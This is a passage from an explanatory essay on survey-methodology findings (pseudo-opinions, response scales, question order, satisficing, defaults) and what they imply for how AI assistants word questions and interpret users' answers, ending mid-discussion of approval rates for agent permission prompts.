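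In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,288 people in Germany about six invented organisations. When there was no "don't know" button, about 86% gave an opinion on the "Environmental Court" but only 40% on the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no hint of what it does. This difference fits Schwarz's account. However, the average answer took about three seconds, and quicker answers were more likely to contain an opinion, so few people can have thought hard about what the names meant. Andersen and colleagues concluded that most were saving effort. Both explanations can be true, since people can notice the word "environmental" and decide they are in favour very quickly. With a "don't know" button, the figures fell to 63% and 7%. In earlier studies, the share of people giving an opinion ranged from about 10% to 70%, so the usual 30% to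 50% depends a great deal on the question and the setting.

An AI assistant can accidentally ask about something that doesn't exist, such as a "flexible family rate" that a hotel doesn't offer or a setting that a program doesn't have. Many users would probably choose an answer anyway, and the assistant could then mistake that answer for confirmation that the rate or setting exists. It should check before asking, and an option such as "I don't know what this is" would catch some of the remaining cases.

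### What people learn from a scale

The answer options can also change what people report about their own behaviour. In 1985 Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. Half chose from a scale that ran in half-hour steps from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other half from one that ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". Of those given the first scale, 16.2% reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the second.

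Hardly anyone remembers how much television they watched each evening, so people estimate. They assume that the researcher knows how much people watch and has put the typical amount near the middle of the scale, and they place themselves relative to that. *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) describes a follow-up that supports this explanation. American students estimated weekly viewing for themselves, a close friend or a "typical undergraduate". For the typical undergraduate, 71% said more than ten hours on a scale with high values and 13% on one with low values, a gap of 58 percentage points. The gap was 37 points for friends and 32 for themselves. The effect grew as students knew less about the person, whereas embarrassment about ticking an extreme answer should have made it largest when they reported on themselves.

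Schwarz and Hippler (1990) report in *Response Alternatives* that the effect disappeared when people could refresh their memory with a television guide. It also disappeared in unpublished experiments in which the researchers said they were still testing the scale, or that it came from a survey of the elderly. People stopped relying on the range once they had reason to think it was uninformative.

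The options can also mislead the person who reads the answer. Experienced doctors judged a symptom that occurred "twice a week" to be more serious when that was a high answer on the patient's checklist than when it was a low one. An assistant that chose the budget ranges itself could similarly conclude that a family likes luxury because they picked the top range.

Suppose the assistant asks the family for their budget per night and offers "under $200", "$200–300", "$300–400" and "over $400". A couple who rarely stay in hotels may decide that $250 is normal, whereas ranges starting at "under $80" would have led them to a lower figure. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) recommends asking for quantities without ranges, which an assistant can do with a number field. If the family doesn't know what hotels cost, the assistant should tell them the actual prices in that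 city so they don't have to guess from the options.

The numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret its labels. When German adults rated their success in life from 0 ("not at all successful") to 10 ("extremely successful"), 34% chose one of the six lowest values. Only 13% did when the scale ran from −5 to +5 with the same labels. People understood "not at all successful" as a lack of success when it was next to a 0, and as failure when it was next to a −5. A developer who asks users to rate an assistant's responses can expect a similar effect. Users might take "not at all helpful" to mean that a response was useless if the label is at 0, but that it did harm if the label is at −5.

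### Open questions, lists and "other"

An *open question* lets people answer in their own words, while a *closed question* makes them choose from a list. The two can produce very different answers. Schuman and Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. The textbook page *other problems with polls* reports that 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only 4.6% gave that answer when the question was open.

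People tick answers on a list that they would leave out of an open answer, partly because it's easier to recognise an answer than to think of one. Schwarz gives more weight to the maxim of quantity, the norm that speakers give the information a listener needs and no more. Someone asked what they did today won't mention taking a shower, because the questioner can take that for granted, but they will tick it on a list, because its inclusion shows that the questioner wants to know. Similarly, a parent who asks for "somewhere quiet" also wants a clean room and a working lock, but leaves them out because they seem obvious.

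Closed lists leave out whatever their author didn't think of. Researchers have often tried to solve this by adding "other", but Krosnick and Presser consider this generally ineffective. They cite a 1951 study and Schuman and Scott (1987), who compared open questions with closed lists on subjects such as the most important problem facing the United States. People tend to keep to the answers they can see. If the list lacks an answer many people would have given, even the ranking of the remaining answers can change, so a researcher who looks only at the order may still be misled.

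One explanation is that "other" alone tells the questioner almost nothing and would be a poor reply in conversation. The "Other" row in AskUserQuestion avoids this problem because users type what they want. But a list also changes what people think the question is about. When researchers asked separately about meals in Chinese, Greek, Italian, American, Mexican and fast-food restaurants, people reported an average of 26.0 visits in three months, compared with 20.5 when a single question covered all restaurants. The list helped them remember, but Schwarz warns that people are likely to leave out visits to any other kind of restaurant, even if a final question asks about "other" ones. A blank text field seems unlikely to do better than that final question.

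Open questions have drawbacks too. In traditional surveys, they take up interviewers' time, and someone has to sort thousands of replies into categories. A language model removes most of that work, although it may misread a reply, as the GPT-3 chatbot often did when it sorted people's answers about news and the economy. The user still has to think of an answer and type it. In *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020) analysed German election surveys in which up to 8% of people gave no answer to the open questions, compared with less than 2% for the closed ones. The difference is modest, but those people had an interviewer sitting opposite them, and a user who is busy with something else may be quicker to skip the question.

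The right format depends on how much the assistant knows about the possible answers. An aircraft seat is by the window, by the aisle or in between, so a closed list covers every answer and the user only has to tap once. A family might dislike a hotel for too many reasons to list, so an open question is worth the extra typing. A list with a free-text field suits the cases in between, where the assistant can guess most of the likely answers. It's nearly as quick as a closed list, but the developer shouldn't count on the text field to make up for a bad list.

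### Whether users trust an assistant's questions in this way

Schwarz concluded that people accept what a question implies when they believe that the questioner is both informed and cooperative. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, participants watched a short film and then answered questions about it, including "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The film had no bus, but a week later these participants were more likely than others to remember one. When other researchers tried leading questions about a car accident, the questions had no such effect if they supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer. In a third study, leading questions had an effect only if the questioner seemed to know about the event.

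An assistant that has just searched forty hotels seems informed, and most users presumably think it's trying to help, though they might be warier of one that belongs to a hotel chain. The computer in the experiment with the engineers is a poor comparison, because it supposedly drew sentences at random. An assistant writes its options in response to the user's request, which is closer to what people thought the psychologist had done.

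Several recent studies test whether people look for intended meanings in what an AI writes or says. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four simulated drones with a voice assistant. For some participants, the assistant left out details they should already have known, such as which drone had a low battery. These participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones, responded sooner and noticed more problems overall. They evidently assumed that the assistant had left out details because they could fill them in themselves.

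Other results suggest that people make such assumptions less readily for a machine. Das and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought an adult had written it, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports that people reading short dialogues credited an AI companion with deliberate intent, but less than they did a human speaker. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its summary of the evidence on irony. When a remark didn't fit its context, most people took it as ironic whatever its source, but less readily if the source was artificial.

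None of these experiments asked people to choose between options that a model had written. Researchers could easily run one that does. They could show everyone the same price ranges from a hotel assistant, tell half of them that the assistant chose the ranges after looking at local prices and the other half that it shows the same ranges for every city, and compare the two groups' budgets. For now, the best guess is that users treat an assistant's options as information, perhaps a little less than they would a person's. The effect may also be weaker in a chat, where users can ask what an option means, than in a window that offers only buttons.

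### Options written by a model

An assistant's list can break Grice's maxims for technical reasons that the user doesn't see. AskUserQuestion requires two to four options, so a model that has found seven suitable hotels has to drop three, and a model that has found only one has to add another. Users who don't know about the limit may conclude that the three missing hotels are unavailable and that the one added as filler is worth considering. The assistant can correct the first misunderstanding by writing "These are four of the seven hotels that fit" above the list.

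Users may also take the list as a guide to what is normal. One extreme item can be enough to shift their judgement of the rest. Schwarz and Hippler describe a German study in which people were more likely to call potatoes and noodles typically German if rice came before them on the list. In the same way, a suite at $900 might make a $300 room look moderate. The assistant may have included the suite only for variety, but a family who would never consider it could still end up paying more. (The order of the options and any option already selected can influence the choice as well.)

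A question can also take a decision for granted. "Would you like the museum tour on Saturday or Sunday?" assumes that the family wants a tour. A parent answering quickly may choose a day without noticing that nobody asked for one. A programming agent might ask whether to delete the old files before or after the backup when the user hadn't planned to delete anything. The user could object in the "Other" field, but only after spotting the assumption. It's safer to ask first whether the user wants something before asking when, or at least to include an option to decline, such as "no tour".

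### What a choice from a list shows

Suppose the assistant asks what matters most in a hotel and lists "quiet", "central" and "cheap", and the user picks "quiet". If the user understood the question and took some care, the assistant can infer that quiet matters more to them than location or price. It can't infer that quiet matters more than a cot for the child, which wasn't on the list. It also can't infer that the user would have mentioned quiet unprompted, since so few people in Schuman and Presser's study came up with the most popular answer themselves. A user who writes "somewhere quiet, please" before seeing any options gives better evidence that noise is on their mind.

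If the user types something under "Other", the assistant has learned that its list was inadequate. If the field stays empty, it has learned much less. Let *p* be the probability, before the user answers, that the list lacks what they want, and let *r* be the probability that a user in this position would say so in the text field. If users who do find their answer on the list never use the field, then

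P(answer missing, given an empty field) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

For example, if 30% of lists lack the right answer and one in five affected users says so, then when a user doesn't say so, the probability that the list lacks the right answer falls only from 30% to about 26%. If nine in ten said so, it would fall to about 4%. These values are invented. Nobody seems to have measured *r*, the share of affected users who speak up, for an assistant, but the survey evidence suggests that it is low.

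Developers could adapt a survey method to estimate how often their lists of options omit a user's answer. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, recommend asking a random sample of people the open version of a question before writing the list, and say that a few such questions add little time or expense. An assistant could ask a small random sample of its users the open version, and the developer could then check how many of their answers the model's usual list would have contained.

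Open questions can also explain a refusal. Singer and Couper asked people for permission to use data about how they had filled in a web survey, such as the time spent on each page. They had promised never to track anyone's browsing, but when they asked people for their reasons, many said they were worried about someone tampering with their computer. With a yes/no question alone, the researchers would have learned only that people refused. When a user declines an approval request, an assistant could add an optional "What worries you about this?" to find out whether the user objects to the action itself or has misunderstood what it would do.

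## How earlier questions change later answers

A question can also change the answer to the next one, which is called a *question-order effect*. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. In answers to the first question, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest, a gap of 18 percentage points. In answers to the second, the figures were 57% and 60%, a gap of 3 points. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses this poll as its main example of the effect.

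*Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* defines an *assimilation effect* as an order effect that brings the answers to neighbouring questions closer together, and a *contrast effect* as one that moves them further apart. Gallup found a contrast effect in 1995, when it asked the same question about the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. In two other Gallup polls, both answers moved in the same direction, so neither term describes the result well. The table leaves out people who didn't give a clear answer, so its Clinton and Gore figures are higher than those above.

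| Who or what the two questions were about | When each came first | When each came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton / Gore is honest | 53% / 76% | 59% / 67% |
| Gingrich / Dole is honest | 48% / 69% | 41% / 71% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people / the reverse | 42% / 46% | 54% / 56% |
| Pete Rose / Joe Jackson should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% / 48% | 54% / 36% |

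Each baseball question began with a reminder of why the player was banned. Rose was accused of gambling on games, and Jackson of taking money to lose the 1919 World Series. By the second question, respondents had therefore just heard about two scandals instead of one.

### Why the order matters

An earlier question can make people consider something they otherwise wouldn't have. In December 2008, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just said whether they approved of President George W. Bush, 88% were dissatisfied, according to *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*. The Bush question presumably made people give the president more weight when they judged the country.

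This fits Tourangeau and Rasinski's account, in which people answer from a sample of their beliefs. Survey researchers call it the *belief-sampling model*. If people simply average the considerations they think of, the size of the push is easy to work out. Suppose someone would have thought of *n* considerations with an average position of *m*, and an earlier question adds one more at position *s*. The answer then changes by

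shift = (s − m) / (n + 1).

Suppose two parents both lean slightly towards a quiet hotel, at +0.4 on a scale from −1 (central) to +1 (quiet). The assistant has just asked which museums they want to visit, which adds a consideration at −0.8. A parent who had already thought of five considerations moves by −0.2, to +0.2, and still prefers quiet. A parent who had thought of only one moves by −0.6, to −0.2, and now says "central". These invented numbers illustrate why the same question can change one person's answer and not another's. The model also predicts smaller order effects on subjects people have thought about a lot. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) cites two field experiments in which order effects on people's opinions about political issues shrank as the US presidential elections of 1988 and 1992 approached.

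An earlier question may lead people to consider a principle when they answer a later one. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. When people were first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said that the United States should admit Communist ones. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) attribute results like this to a norm of fairness that many people think of only when they reach the second question.

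An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. A medium-sized block of metal feels light to someone who has just lifted a heavy one. Similarly, a 20-minute walk to the museum might seem short to a user who has just answered a question about a 50-minute one. This kind of comparison makes the two answers more different, whereas an earlier question that brings an extra consideration to mind usually makes them more alike.

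Answers to related questions can also differ more because people leave out what they have already said. In conversation, people rarely ask the same thing twice in a row, so a listener who hears two similar questions assumes the second is about something else. This matters most for *part-whole questions*, where one question covers part of what the other covers. Suppose an assistant asks "How was the hotel?" and then "How was the trip?" A user who hated the hotel but loved everything else might give the trip a low rating because the hotel is fresh in their mind, or a high one because they assume the second question excludes the hotel. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell how the user interpreted the question. A developer who asks people to rate a response's tone and then its overall quality has the same problem, because some raters may count the tone twice and others may leave it out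 of the overall rating.

### How large and reliable the effects are

Most of the classic experiments are American and decades old. Stark and colleagues repeated two of them between 2013 and 2015, with 25,640 people in twelve countries.

In the first, from 1947, support for letting businesses spend money on election campaigns rose from 13% to 24% when the question followed one about labour unions, while support for letting unions do so fell from 23% to 16% when it followed the question about businesses. Support shifted the same way in the new American sample, but by only 5.1 and 5.6 points. Support for letting businesses spend also rose by 4 to 6 points in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The order had no effect in Norway, Sweden or either of two German samples, where people were about equally willing to let unions and businesses contribute. The fairness explanation predicts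 this, since people who already treat both sides alike have nothing to correct. Iceland didn't fit this explanation, because people there favoured businesses but the order didn't affect their answers about unions.

The other experiment was about abortion. In 1979, 61% of Americans said that a married woman who didn't want more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Only 48% did when they had first answered a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In the repeat, asking about the defect first also lowered support in every country but Japan, by amounts ranging from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in Germany. The 5.5-point drop in one of the two American samples was not quite statistically significant. The order of the questions never changed support for abortion in the case of a birth defect by more than 3.5 points.

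This effect is well established, but its cause isn't. The question about the woman who wants no more children doesn't give her exact reasons, so people who have already answered a question about a birth defect might assume that this isn't one of them. However, when other researchers asked people in 1985 to explain their answers to the question about not wanting more children, nobody mentioned birth defects. Not wanting more children might also seem a weak reason compared with a serious defect. That explanation requires people to find one reason better than the other, but in Norway 86% accepted each reason when it came first. Norwegian support for the woman who wanted no more children still fell by 11 points when the question about the defect came first.

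Some pairs of questions show no order effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity, one about Germany and the other about Europe, and the order made no detectable difference to the answers. An ordinary pair of questions is likely to show a smaller effect than the famous experiments did, since those became famous because the order mattered.

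Education made little difference. Stark and colleagues had expected the fairness norm to affect less educated people more, but found no consistent pattern. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that expert users are unaffected.

Question order affected comparisons between groups much less than it affected the percentages themselves. Stark and colleagues correlated countries' results when a question came first with their results when it came second, and got correlations between .91 and .99, so the countries ranked in nearly the same order either way. But a comparison is unreliable if the question order differs between the results being compared. Pew Research Center once found that 72% of people put maintaining Social Security and Medicare benefits ahead of reducing the deficit when the question came late in a survey, and that fewer did when it came early. Pew decided not to report a trend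 since its previous survey, because the order might have produced the apparent change in opinion. An assistant that saves a user's preferences could mistake an effect of question order for a change in preference, so it should save the context along with each answer. If a family chose "central" in March after planning museum visits and "quiet" in June after discussing bedtimes, their taste in hotels may not have changed.

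### A regularity in the shifts

Order effects are hard to predict, but they seem to follow a precise rule when two yes/no questions come one after the other. Wang and Busemeyer call it the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question". For questions A and B,

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes).

The share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders. In the Clinton and Gore poll, it was 4.47% + 17.67% = 22.14% when Clinton came first, and 19.91% + 2.55% = 22.46% when Gore came first. But the order changed how many people called both men honest (49% when Clinton came first, 56% when Gore did) and how many called neither honest (29% when Clinton came first, 21% when Gore did).

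Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum physics, where measuring one property of a particle can change the result of measuring another. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, stress that they are borrowing the mathematics, not suggesting that the brain is a quantum computer. In the simplest version of the model, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1. "Clinton is honest" and "Clinton is not honest" are two lines at right angles, and Gore has his own pair of lines at an angle to Clinton's. The probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's projection onto that answer's line, which equals cos² of the angle between them. Once the person answers, the arrow moves onto the line for that answer, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from its new position.

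In Wang and Busemeyer's example, the arrow begins close to "Gore is honest", so the chance of a yes is 96% for Gore if he comes first, compared with 70% for Clinton if he comes first. The two "yes" lines are 45° apart, so the chance of a yes to the second question is cos² 45°, or 50%, whatever the person answers first. The gap between the two men therefore disappears when each comes second. The equality also follows, because if the "yes" lines are at an angle δ, the chance that the second answer differs from the first is sin² δ, whichever question comes first.

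In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the rule on 70 national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each. Four were Gallup polls and 66 came from Pew, according to Inside Science. When changing the question order made one kind of mixed answer more common, the other kind became rarer by a similar amount, with a correlation of −.82 across the surveys. This close fit is impressive because the researchers had no adjustable numbers to improve it.

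The equality should hold only if nothing besides answering the first question changes the context of the second. The baseball poll broke this condition by including reminders, and its shares of mixed answers were 34% and 19%. A developer could use the equality to check a form. If a pair of questions clearly violates it, something besides the first answer, such as explanatory text between the questions, is probably influencing the second answer.

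A successful prediction doesn't prove a theory right. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) pointed out in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* that the simplest quantum model also makes a stricter prediction. The share of people who say yes to Gore after saying yes to Clinton should equal the share who say yes to Clinton after saying yes to Gore. Gallup's figures give 92% and 74%. The researchers checked 72 data sets, including the 70 surveys, and 65 failed at least one such test. The other seven showed no order effect for a quantum model to explain. More complicated versions, in which an answer corresponds to a plane or a larger space instead of a line, avoid this criticism, but the researchers argued that those versions need strict tests of their own.

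There is also an explanation that needs no quantum mathematics. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, assume that people judge how likely a statement is by sampling from memory and counting, with some random mistakes. Whatever they counted in favour of the first statement stays active and is more likely to turn up in the next sample. Costello and Watts showed that this process also produces the QQ equality. Unlike the quantum model, it predicts the direction of the effect as well:

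change in "yes" to A after B = s × p(B) × [p(A given B) − p(A)],

where *s* is the chance of sampling an item that is already active. If people who say yes to B are especially likely to say yes to A, asking B first should raise agreement with A. Across the 72 data sets, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of .41. For the 17 with the largest order effects, it was .71.

Those correlations somewhat overstate how well the model fits, because both sides of the comparison use some of the same survey percentages. The formula also gets half of the Clinton and Gore poll wrong. Because people who trusted one man tended to trust the other, it predicts that both would gain from being asked about second, but Gore lost. The QQ equality is therefore better supported than either explanation of it. It is still of limited use to an assistant, because it describes how many people give mixed answers,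 not what any one of them would have said if the questions had come in the other order.

### Rating one item after another

People who label training data or compare outputs often judge dozens of items in a row, and each item can affect how they judge the next. Beck and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw the items. For example, a mediocre response may look good after three terrible ones, and a model trained on the ratings would then learn to rate it too highly.

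Randomising the order works better with many raters than with a single user. If each rater sees the items in a different order, no response always benefits from following a bad one, so the influence of neighbouring items partly averages out. Randomising doesn't help if the whole set changes, as when a developer collects ratings of an old model's outputs one month and a new model's the next. Raters who have only seen excellent responses may become stricter, so the developer should mix in some of the old outputs to check for this.

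### How an assistant should order its questions

An assistant can learn little about a particular user from even a well-measured order effect. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 57% called Clinton honest when the question about him came second, and 50% did when it came first. So at least 7 of every 57 people who said yes when he came second, about one in eight, would not have done so had he come first. Nothing in their answers identifies them. The true number may be higher, because 7 points is the net change, and the order could have moved 15 people in every hundred towards yes and 8 away from it. A pair of questions with no average effect may likewise still sway individuals in opposite directions. An assistant that knew the average effect could be less confident in every "yes", but it would make things worse by changing some of them to "no".

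The assistant should therefore order its questions well from the start, usually asking general questions before specific ones. In the abortion experiment, answers to the specific question barely depended on the order, while answers to the more general one often moved by ten points or more, so leaving the specific question until later does little harm. An assistant planning a trip could begin with "What matters most to you in a hotel?" and then ask about breakfast or parking. If it began with parking, the family might mention the car and forget the motorbikes.

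Someone who has just thought about American reporters in Russia may have a more considered view of Russian reporters in America, so asking first doesn't make an answer truer. To learn what is already on a user's mind, the assistant should ask before giving any reminders. To help the user make a decision they won't regret, it should first raise whatever they are likely to overlook, such as street noise or a cancellation fee. When booking a hotel, it can do both by starting with an open question, then raising these points, and asking the user to choose at the end.

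Unrelated questions are best kept apart. Tourangeau and Rasinski's inflation questions raised support for the Monetary Control Bill only when they were asked in a block just before the question about it. Showing four questions in one window makes this kind of influence more likely. A user who has just set a strict limit on the price of a room may still be thinking about saving money when answering a question about travel insurance. The assistant can ask about insurance later, when it has found the flights and the user can see what the policy would cover. Separating the questions with filler would waste the user's time.

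For an expensive or irreversible choice, the assistant can ask again in a different context. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested something similar with 325 people and twelve pairs of issues. Participants answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, then a related question, then the first question again. The standard deviation of each person's changes, a measure of how widely they varied, averaged about 10 points, but it was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. Some people's answers were therefore much steadier than others', which an assistant can't see from a single reply. Nobody answered the same question twice without the related one in between, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that question from ordinary unreliability.

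A repeated answer is less informative than a changed one. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argued that on many questions people will give the same answer again whatever comes in between. They may remember their first answer or want to seem consistent. Busemeyer and Wang tried to prevent this by making participants memorise three-digit numbers and by asking what they thought "at this moment". An assistant can't reasonably ask users to memorise numbers, but it can change the context of the question. If the family chose "central" straight after talking about museums, the assistant could ask again before payment by showing two hotels, one beside the museum on a busy road and one in a side street twenty minutes away.

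## Answers given with little effort

Showing the family two hotels before payment helps only if somebody compares them. A parent who wants to finish booking may tap the top hotel, and the assistant will take the tap as confirmation. Survey researchers use the word *satisficing* for giving an answer that is merely good enough, to save effort. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s, and the political psychologist Jon Krosnick turned the idea into a theory of survey answers in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991).

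In *weak satisficing*, people go through all four stages of answering but do each one carelessly. Someone choosing among four hotels might notice that the first has good reviews and pick it without reading about the others. In *strong satisficing*, people skip retrieval and judgement. They glance at the question and pick something that looks reasonable, or anything at all if nothing stands out. Krosnick and Presser describe a continuum from thorough answers to strong satisficing, with most careless answers somewhere in between.

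According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes likelier as the question gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic, and motivation includes the belief that the answer will be useful to someone. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give the formula:

p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

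The *a*s are weights. These quantities have no natural units, so the formula is mainly a claim about how they combine. If all the weights are 1 and a person's ability times motivation is 10, raising the difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the result from 0.1 to 0.2. If ability times motivation is only 2, the same change raises the result from 0.5 to 1. Hard questions should therefore harm answers most among people who are already struggling or bored.

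### The order of the options

People reading a list on a screen usually start at the top. They tend to look for reasons to accept an option rather than reject it, and since most lists contain plausible options, they soon find one. Their attention then fades, and thoughts about the first options interfere with considering the later ones, so they choose early options more often (a *primacy effect*). When someone reads the list aloud, the second option interrupts thinking about the first, and the last is still fresh in memory when the speaker stops, so listeners choose late options more often (a *recency effect*). Rating scales seem to be an exception, because people favour the points that come first whether they read or hear them. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people find several neighbouring points acceptable and choose the first of these.

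The best measurements of response order effects come from telephone surveys. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup surveys, each with two options. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when people heard it last instead of first. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments and the first option in 1.8%.

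An average of two points is small, but some people and some questions were much more affected than others. The gain was 2.89 points among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.57 among those with at least some college education. It was almost two points larger when the options were whole sentences rather than single words. Difficult wording had a strong effect on the least educated group and almost none on the most educated, as Krosnick's formula predicts. An earlier analysis had found that older people were more susceptible, but Holbrook and colleagues found no age difference. They suspect the earlier result reflected education, since older Americans in the 1970s had spent fewer years at school than younger ones.

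The size of the recency effect also depended on how the question was worded. People who hear "Which of the following…" know to wait for the whole list, and these questions had the largest effects. The effect was about 1.5 points smaller when the question sounded complete before the options came, as in "How do you feel about the president? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" People may start to form their own answer in the short pause. A voice assistant could copy this by asking "What sort of location would you like?" and pausing before it adds "Somewhere quiet, or somewhere central?" But Holbrook and colleagues warn that people may answer such questions just as carelessly and just choose a different option.

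### Saying yes, and other shortcuts

Acquiescence has a larger effect than the order of the options. Krosnick and Presser summarise three ways of measuring it:

- In 10 studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement on average, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- In 8 studies, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when the question offered both sides.
- In 7 studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.

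They estimate the overall effect at about 10% and recommend avoiding yes/no and agree/disagree questions altogether, because people answer more reliably when they choose between competing views. An assistant can easily follow this advice by asking "Shall I book the hotel by the museum or the one in the side street?" instead of "Shall I book the hotel by the museum?", which invites a yes.

The remaining symptoms belong to strong satisficing. People may choose to keep things as they are, give every item the same rating, or say "don't know" to avoid working out an opinion. Identical ratings are a particular problem for preference queries. If a rater gives a response 4 out of 5 for accuracy, tone and usefulness without thinking about any of them, accurate responses will appear in the data to have a good tone too. *Satisficing*, an early report on the theory, warned that careless answers can "dramatically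 distort" correlations.

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015 to see how well the evidence supported the theory. For each symptom, they counted the studies that found more of it where the theory predicts more, and those that found the opposite.

| Symptom | Studies that examined it | Found what the theory predicts | Found the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of option order | 33 | 22 | 6 |
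| "Don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Same rating for everything | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, clearly exists, but its link to low effort has replicated poorly. People may also say yes out of politeness or deference, which some cultures encourage more than others. The evidence linking identical ratings to low effort is just as mixed. Only one study looked at whether people endorse the status quo and only two looked at random answers, so those parts of the theory have hardly been tested. Of the 64 studies that could have checked whether difficulty, ability and motivation multiply each other's effects, half reported such an interaction.

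A deeper weakness is that hardly any of these researchers measured effort directly. They inferred it from symptoms such as a row of identical ratings, and when the symptoms didn't appear, they usually concluded that people had been careful, not that the theory was wrong. Journals also prefer positive results. The theory still helps predict which questions will go wrong, but a symptom is weak evidence that a particular person wasn't trying.

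### Long forms, defaults and recommendations

Fatigue should make people more careless as a form goes on. In the Gallup experiments, each earlier question added about 0.03 points to the recency effect, so fifty questions added about 1.5, but there was no reliable increase within the first twenty. A window with four questions is therefore unlikely to tire anyone, and cutting it to three will probably help little. But a programming session can involve dozens of approval requests, and shortening each window doesn't reduce that number. Short questionnaires can also produce these effects, since the Gallup interviews did so and lasted 18 minutes or less on average.

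A pre-filled answer takes even less effort than the first option on a list, because the user only has to leave it alone. Krosnick's theory implies that defaults should strongly attract careless users. Careful users may keep them too, because they take a default as advice, as Schwarz's account of cooperative conversation predicts. If the assistant has already ticked "free cancellation", a parent may reasonably think that most families want it and that the assistant had a reason for ticking it. Someone who knows nothing about cancellation terms might do better by following the suggestion than by trying to work out an answer.

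A developer can reverse a default to measure how many people follow it. The experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) first nudged website visitors towards agreeing to tracking, and a follow-up preselected "Do Not Agree" instead. Suppose 70% of users end up with travel insurance when the box starts ticked and 40% when it starts empty. The default accounts for the 30-point difference, but the developer can't tell from these figures whether the users it swayed were careless or took the tick as advice.

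To find out whether users keep a ticked box because they take it as advice or because they want to save effort, the developer could tell some of them that the program ticked it at random. Those who took the tick as advice would lose their reason to keep it, while those saving effort would still leave it alone. Similarly, people in the experiments stopped relying on the range of a scale once they heard that the researchers were still testing it. The developer would need to interpret the result with some caution, because the notice might also make careless users look at the box.

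Marking an option as "recommended" makes the advice explicit, and putting that option first makes users even more likely to choose it. Following a recommendation is a sensible way to delegate a decision, but the assistant learns little from it about the user's taste. If an assistant guesses that a family wants quiet and they tap the quiet hotel it recommends, their choice mostly reflects its guess. The assistant should go ahead with the booking but record that the family accepted a recommendation, not that they prefer quiet. When it wants to learn what they prefer, it should leave every option unselected and unmarked.

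Some defaults are still worthwhile. Users will overlook some questions whatever the developer does, so a default should be the choice that causes the least trouble if nobody notices it. The travel form described earlier sets its $150 insurance option to "no", so users who miss the question aren't charged, though a family that later has to cancel may be worse off without the insurance.

### Approving what an agent does

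Programming agents provide the best figures on approvals because they ask for so many. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite another published figure for the same product, 93%. Neither figure shows whether people read the requests. Suppose users read a share *c* of requests and would accept a share *s* of those they read, and approve all the others unread. Then

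approval rate = (1 − c) + c × s.

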